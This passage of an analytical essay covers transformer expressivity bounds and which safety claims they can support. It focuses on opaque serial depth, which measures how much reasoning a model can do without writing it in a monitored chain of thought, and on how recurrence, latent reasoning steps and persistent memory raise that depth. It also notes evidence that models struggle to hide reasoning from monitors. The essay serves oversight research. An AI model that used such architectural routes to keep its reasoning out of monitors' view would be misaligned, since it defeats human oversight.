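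With these labels, the causal network without blank tokens fell to chance by 100 bits. The network without a mask stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and the causal network with blank tokens did better, on average over three runs. So blank tokens helped only when the labels gave the steps of a known solution, and the causal networks differed in their labels as well as their tokens.

The experiment also does not confirm the theorem in the paper's title, which says that blank tokens enlarge the set of computable functions when numbers have a fixed precision. London and Kanade meant the experiment to represent precision that grows with input length, and they could not prove the same result for that setting. A feed-forward layer with 100 hidden units is wide enough for the zigzag at 100 bits, so unless their layers were narrower, the causal network could have computed parity but did not learn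 to.

Altabaa and colleagues found the same dependence on labels in another task, deciding whether a graph contains a given edge. Their transformers failed when training scored only the final answer and succeeded when it scored an answer for every edge. The researchers also tested chains of lookups, in which the result of one lookup is the key for the next. Transformers learned a single lookup at every length up to 256, learned two in a row only at length 8, and never learned three.

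Chains like these are easy to express, but *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) lists many studies in which gradient training failed to learn them. Existing proofs of this difficulty typically show that some worst-case function in a class is hard to learn, so they provide little evidence about any particular function. Training can provably learn a single fixed function if it starts from contrived weights, so results about what training cannot find depend on the training procedure.

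### Smooth functions

Nath and colleagues based their claim that transformers cannot approximate smooth functions partly on experiments. They generated 200,000 training examples and 20,000 test examples from formulas with logarithms, exponentials and polynomials. They trained one set of transformers to output the function's value and another to choose among five classes made by rounding it. They repeated the training five times for each network and counted a failure whenever the correct answer was not the one nearest to the output. With 15 layers, the failure rate was about 0.8 for exact values and 0.30 for the classes.

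The two rates are not comparable. If the 20,000 test values were single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbors would be 0.00005 apart, so an error of 0.00003 would count as a failure. With five equally common classes, the output only has to land in the right fifth of that range. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is strict for exact values and also report a looser version, which counts an output as correct if the right answer is among the k nearest. The gap remained, but the looser version doesn't give the size of the errors either.

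They tried token dimensions from 4 to 512, and 32 worked best for exact values. A wider network can compute anything a narrower one can, so the worse results above 32 must come from the training or the limited data. By contrast, the errors of the transformers that Yan and colleagues trained on wave and flow equations fell quickly as the data grew.

### Limits and possibilities

These experiments support the argument in the essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* that universality is too common a property to explain why neural networks work well, as Sutherland's example of decision trees showed. The essay instead emphasizes how efficiently a network represents the functions that occur in practice, and notes that training selects from a small part of what the network could represent. For example, a layer of a few ReLU units can fold the interval [0,1] in half, and twenty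 such layers give a zigzag with about a million straight pieces. Training doesn't find functions like this. The essay cites a 2019 study by Hanin and Rolnick in which trained ReLU networks had far fewer pieces than the maximum.

If no setting of a network's weights computes the target, no amount of data or computing power will help, because training always returns some setting of the weights. A proof that a suitable setting exists, however, leaves open whether training will find it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) calls expressivity theory an outer boundary that does not depend on training, and places practical transformers far inside it.

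The study by Altabaa and colleagues offers a test of this asymmetry. They worked out which of 19 tasks would be easy or hard under each of seven theories of what transformers can do. They then trained small transformers and called a task easy if any run reached 90% accuracy, adjusted for guessing, at the largest size. Their results, counted by type of prediction, are as follows.

| Theory | Simplified picture of a transformer | "Hard" predictions that held | "Easy" predictions that held |
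|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head copies from one position; causal | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| AC⁰ | Each head copies from one position; no mask | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| TC⁰ | Softmax with limited precision | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Heads only average over earlier positions | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 |
| MPC | Tokens exchange short messages and compute without limit | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later tokens | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
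| Sensitivity | Training fails on highly sensitive functions | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |
| Total | | 34 of 40 | 47 of 83 |

The "hard" predictions held 85% of the time and the "easy" ones 57%. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Of the 19 tasks, 11 turned out to be hard, so always predicting "hard" would have been right 58% of the time.

All six failed "hard" predictions come from theories that reduce attention to copying from one position or to plain averaging. Softmax attention can do both, so the limits of those simplified models do not apply to it. TC⁰ is a proven upper limit for softmax attention with limited precision, and its two "hard" predictions held. Both concern whether a path connects two points in a graph, and they depend on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than related classes. Three theories correctly predicted that parity would be hard, but for the wrong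 reason, since their simplified transformers cannot compute it and real ones can.

C-RASP's "easy" predictions were much more accurate than those of TC⁰. A task counts as easy under C-RASP only if a short program that compiles into a transformer can solve it, but under TC⁰ it counts as easy whenever the TC⁰ limit doesn't rule it out. A simple construction may therefore be some evidence that training will succeed, though five of C-RASP's six successes are tasks that count as easy under every applicable theory.

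Even limits that hold for real transformers apply only to the targets they identify and the uses they cover. The lower bounds on size do not identify which Hölder functions are hard to approximate, and the TC⁰ limit does not cover models that generate intermediate tokens.

Altabaa and colleagues also gave most of the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. None reached 90% on majority at 128 bits. The four-layer network had learned majority at 256 bits, so the failure of these much larger models can't come from a limit on what the architecture can compute. Altabaa and colleagues suggest the training data, the training recipe and the way the models split text into tokens as possible causes. With reasoning on, GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved most of the task settings.

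## Which safety claims need a size bound, and do they have one?

A limit on what a network can represent holds however the network is trained, so it could support a strong safety claim. The kind of limit needed depends on the claim.

A claim that a model of a certain size cannot plan a cyberattack requires a lower bound, a size below which no network can do the task. A claim that a filter of a certain size can recognize dangerous requests to within a stated error requires an upper bound on the size needed, with all constants included. That bound has to cover the largest error on any input, because an attacker chooses the inputs. A claim that a risk starts at a certain scale requires both bounds, and they have to be close together because nobody knows whether a network with a size between them can have the ability.

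| Claim | Bound it needs | Best figure for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| A network of this size cannot do the task | Lower bound | 2,048 parameters of 32 bits each |
| A network of this size can do the task within 0.1 | Upper bound with constants, in the largest error | 8 × 10²⁰ parameters |
| The ability appears at this size | Both, close together | The two differ by a factor of 4 × 10¹⁷ |

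The table's figures are for approximating any Lipschitz function of eight numbers. The lower bound comes from counting bits, and the upper bound comes from Shi and Liao's construction, the smallest of the earlier ones that use only softmax and ReLU. There is no comparable lower bound for a particular task, such as writing malware, because the bounds in this literature apply to the hardest function in a class without identifying it.

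Claims about storage do have a size bound. A list of a trillion random 128-bit encryption keys takes up 16 terabytes, while the weights of Qwen3.8 take up 4.8 terabytes at 16 bits each, so the model cannot have memorized the whole list. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store about 7% of the keys. The storage limit is a guarantee with no hidden constants, but it protects privacy only weakly, because a single key takes 16 bytes and a thief may need only one.

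Parameter count limits computation much less. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any polynomial-time problem if it can write out enough intermediate steps, and a prompt can supply information that the weights lack. A size limit might still restrict what a model can do without writing out intermediate steps, and the best-developed numerical safety limit in this area is of that kind.

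### Opaque serial depth

Reasoning models work through a problem in text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. AI companies monitor this text for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to rely on this monitoring. Inside a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a token that the model writes. A long enough chain of reasoning, in which each step needs the previous result, therefore has to pass through the text.

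Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) put a number on this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They measure the depth of a circuit instead of counting layers, because it is unclear what counts as a layer (whether a normalization step does, for example). Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or applies a piecewise analytic function, such as ReLU or an exponential, to one number. The depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, so gates that work in parallel count only once.

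The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and has size at most polynomial in the number of parameters. The size condition rules out giant lookup tables, which can compute any function at a depth of about the number of input values. The condition makes little difference for current transformers, because their depth is typically far below the number of input values. It would matter for a future architecture that takes many more steps than it has input values.

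Their worked example has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

first hidden layer: multiply by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1) = 2

second hidden layer: multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2), apply ReLU (1) = 4

output: multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2) = 3

The longest path has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a language model's opaque serial depth as the greatest depth of computation between points they treat as interpretable. In a standard transformer, these points are the tokens it reads and writes. The count restarts at every token, so opaque serial depth equals the depth of a single pass through the network at the longest context. They calculated upper bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, and wrote a program that does the calculation in seconds.

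| Model | Depth for n tokens | Longest context | Depth there, by hand | Depth there, by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8·log₂ n | 32,768 tokens | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20·log₂ n | 131,072 tokens | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Depth grows slowly with both context length and parameter count. Doubling the context adds 8 steps to the smaller model's depth and 20 to the larger one's, and about 27 times as many parameters raise the depth by a factor of only 2.6. For a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters and a context of 512 tokens, the program computes a depth of 4,096, less than for the one-billion-parameter Gemma.

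### What recurrence and unreadable steps do to the formula

Architecture matters far more. With L layers, n tokens and d numbers per token, the bounds are as follows.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | O(L·(log n + log d)) |
| Recurrent network | O((L + n)·log d) |
| Transformer that runs all its layers r times per token | r times the depth of one run |
| Transformer with s unreadable steps of reasoning | O(s·L·(log n + log d)) |
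| Model with unreadable memory that lasts between sessions | No bound in terms of L, n and d |

In a standard transformer, each layer adds up lists of at most about n or d numbers, which takes a logarithmic number of steps when the numbers are added in pairs. A recurrent layer passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so an opaque path can run along the whole sequence. At Gemma 3 1B's size of 32,768 tokens and 1,152 numbers per token, that path would have about 360,000 steps, ignoring constant factors. Some recurrent designs can be computed in far fewer sequential steps. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, notes that Mamba normally runs one token at a time but has an equivalent parallel form, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

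Unreadable steps multiply the bound on depth. Meta's COCONUT method feeds a model's final hidden state back in as the next input, with no token in between. A thousand such steps in Gemma 3 1B would raise the bound from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. A persistent memory of stored activations removes the bound, because each session can build on the unreadable results of the last.

A parameter count is a poor warning sign here because a looped transformer, like Xu and Sato's, reuses the same weights. Running its layers eight times multiplies the depth by eight and adds no parameters.

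### What the number bounds

The Gemma figures are upper bounds on depth, and upper bounds can be very loose. The small network above has a single input, so it computes a piecewise-linear function of one number. The definition counts any such function as one gate, so, read literally, it gives that network a depth of 1, not 9.

Methods of counting also differ. Redwood's rule of thumb for a standard transformer is

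depth ≈ L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ n + 17), with each logarithm rounded up.

Redwood's gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so each does more computation. For Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, the rule gives about 2,000, less than half the figure calculated by hand. Redwood also replaces the requirement that the circuit be polynomial in size with a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates, since polynomial size has no clear meaning for a single network.

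To conclude that a model must write down its reasoning on some task, one needs both a bound on the model's depth and a proof that the task takes more steps than that bound allows. No one has proved the second part for any real task. Each gate takes at most two inputs, so a task that depends on all of a million input numbers needs at least 20 steps, but this is far below the model's depth bound of 4,490.

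Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on a conjecture instead. Complexity theorists widely believe that some polynomial-time problems have no circuits of depth O(log n). If so, planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions under uncertainty, is one of them. Proving the conjecture would also show that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which is still an open question. Even a proof might not help with actual models. A task that needed (log₂ n)² steps would take about 400 steps for a million inputs, and more than 4,490 only beyond about 10²⁰ inputs.

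Some tasks are also shallower than they look. A circuit can track five cups through 1,000 shuffles in ten rounds of about three gates each, instead of 1,000 steps, by combining neighboring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. So the evidence that hard tasks need a chain of thought is mostly experimental. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite tests on tasks that models could do well only by reasoning in text, and the models struggled to hide that reasoning from a monitor.

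Low depth does not guarantee readable text either. Redwood counts a token as an interpretable point if the model first learned its meaning from ordinary human material, even if later training has made the chain of thought illegible. It chose this rule so that a company can calculate the depth before training begins. Redwood acknowledges that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high depth from long chains of operations that each take very little compute, and considers this a flaw in its definition. It also acknowledges that the measure does not change if deeply recurrent models switch from exchanging text to exchanging unreadable states.

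### What companies disclosed in 2026

In January 2026, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, advised developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need the chain of thought for serial reasoning. The advice applies until interpretability methods can offer similar insight into a model.

In early September, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also called looping, in part of its new model Astra. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) found that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it would set for other companies. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said monitoring might become harder,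 but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

Pachocki also said that the computations of current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture when it released the model, so outsiders cannot calculate a depth from this ratio. Redwood estimates that every open-source reasoning model has a depth of 17,000 or less, and would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that. It adds that even a doubling through looping would equal years of ordinary growth in depth.

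Astra's chain of thought became less informative. Its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower scores than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests. The cause is disputed. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) argues that looping does not explain the change and that stronger models simply make fewer mistakes and need to write out less of their reasoning. Redwood considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

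Depth limits how much unwritten reasoning a model can do, but it doesn't measure how much the model does. Training may increase that amount at the same depth by making better use of the steps available. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better, and also after some architectural changes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence for the link with perplexity.

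Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would express each figure as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated by the same published method. This would avoid the problem with Pachocki's ratio, since anyone could calculate the reference model's depth.

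Third parties would verify the reports without seeing the architecture, perhaps by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Companies would also share evidence on monitorability about every six months, including evidence from attempts to train models to hide their reasoning. They would also publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning. Redwood suggests measuring what models can do without a chain of thought as an additional or alternative indicator.

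### Arguments from universality alone

Some arguments skip size bounds and rely directly on transformers being universal approximators. An optimistic version is that safe behavior is some function from inputs to outputs and transformers can approximate any such function, so a safe transformer exists and making AI safe is only a matter of training.

A network that refuses every request is safe and can be very small, so no theorem is needed to show that a safe network exists. People also want the network to be useful, so the target has to be a function that gives a helpful and harmless reply to every input. Nobody has written that function down. If it exists and is continuous, universality guarantees that some network approximates it closely, but doesn't bound the network's size. The same theorem applies to any dangerous continuous function, and Sutherland's enormous decision trees could approximate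 either one.

The size a transformer needs to approximate the safe and useful function is unknown. The worst-case formula guarantees almost nothing for long inputs, even with the 2.4 trillion parameters of Qwen3.8. If harmfulness depended smoothly on eight numbers that summarize the text, the guaranteed error at that size would be about 0.03, ignoring constants. So the argument depends on the dimension and smoothness of the target function, and nobody knows either for any definition of harm.

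The word "only" in the conclusion is also wrong, because training can miss a solution that a single block could represent, as the experiments on eight-bit parity showed.

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) uses the universal approximation theorem to argue that every useful universal approximator must fail catastrophically, and compares this to the second law of thermodynamics. Its main theorem has three premises. The first is that almost every smooth function is full of singularities, at which it behaves catastrophically. The second is that real tasks require such functions, which the paper infers from the presence of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer) in every kind of network. The third is that a universal approximator can approximate these functions. The paper concludes that the approximator must contain the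 same failures.

The premise about smooth functions is a misreading of a theorem by Whitney, which shows that the singularities of typical smooth maps from a plane to a plane lie along smooth curves. These curves have no area, so the singularities are far from dense. A function also flattens out in some direction at a singularity. For example, x² has a singularity at 0, and moving from 0 to 0.01 changes its value by only 0.0001.

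Adversarial examples don't support the premise about real tasks either, because they show that a network is unstable at a point where the task is stable. An invisible change to a photograph of a panda can make a network answer "gibbon", but the correct answer is still "panda".

The last premise treats a property of a family of networks as a property of each member. A family that can approximate erratic functions also contains networks that compute well-behaved ones, and a deployed model is a single network. Yao tries to justify the step by arguing that large networks come close to every smooth function, so a randomly chosen network almost surely has the properties of a typical function. But networks can come close to every smooth function without having the properties of a typical one. Similarly, fractions come arbitrarily close to every real number, but the decimal expansion of every fraction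 ends or repeats, and that of a typical real number does neither.

Yao does offer a number, in what the paper calls the "Impossibility Sandwich". The claim is that the smallest useful network is larger than the largest safe one. In an example with two inputs, where inputs may shift by δ = 0.001, the share of unstable inputs for a network with W parameters is supposed to be at least

1 − exp(−0.347 · W/δ).

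Keeping that share below 1% requires W to be less than about 0.00003 parameters. Yao says only that a useful network must be large, without giving a minimum size. The missing figure hardly matters, because every network has more than 0.00003 parameters, so the argument depends entirely on the formula for safe networks.

That formula fails for a one-parameter network that outputs the parameter's value for every input. The output never changes, yet the formula gives an unstable share of almost 100%. It also gives a larger unstable share for smaller shifts, although any network that is stable under large shifts is also stable under small ones.

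The theorem of Baader and colleagues on checkable networks contradicts Yao's conclusion. It shows that for any stable continuous target, there is a network almost exactly as stable, and interval analysis can confirm its stability. Such networks may have to be enormous, so Yao could still be right that no network of practical size is both useful and stable on some task. Proving this would require a lower bound on the size of stable networks for that task, which Yao's paper does not provide.

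### What research funders ask of theory

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on risks from misaligned AI. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two goals: preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and designing systems that don't try to.

Many of the questions in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* concern error. Some methods for overseeing advanced AI guarantee honest behavior in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. If ε is one in a million and a system answers a billion questions a day, that still allows 1,000 failures a day, and an adversary would look for them. *Learning Theory* asks how to restrict what a system can do in those remaining cases. It also asks how much harm an attacker of limited power could cause through a system's mistakes, which could range from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a hundredfold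 overdose. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, it asks how many malicious examples are needed to reach a given error rate.

One question in the agenda is at what scale signs of deceptive goals would spike, and whether scaling laws could forecast that scale. Size bounds alone can't answer this, because a network large enough to represent a deceptive strategy might not learn one. A lower bound on the size needed to represent such a strategy could rule it out in smaller models, but proving that bound would first require defining the strategy precisely as a function.

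UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* seeks formal guarantees and impossibility results for methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. None of its learning-theory questions is about how many parameters a task requires. Its closest question to approximation theory is which factors determine the exponents of scaling laws, and it names the dimension of the data manifold as one possible factor.
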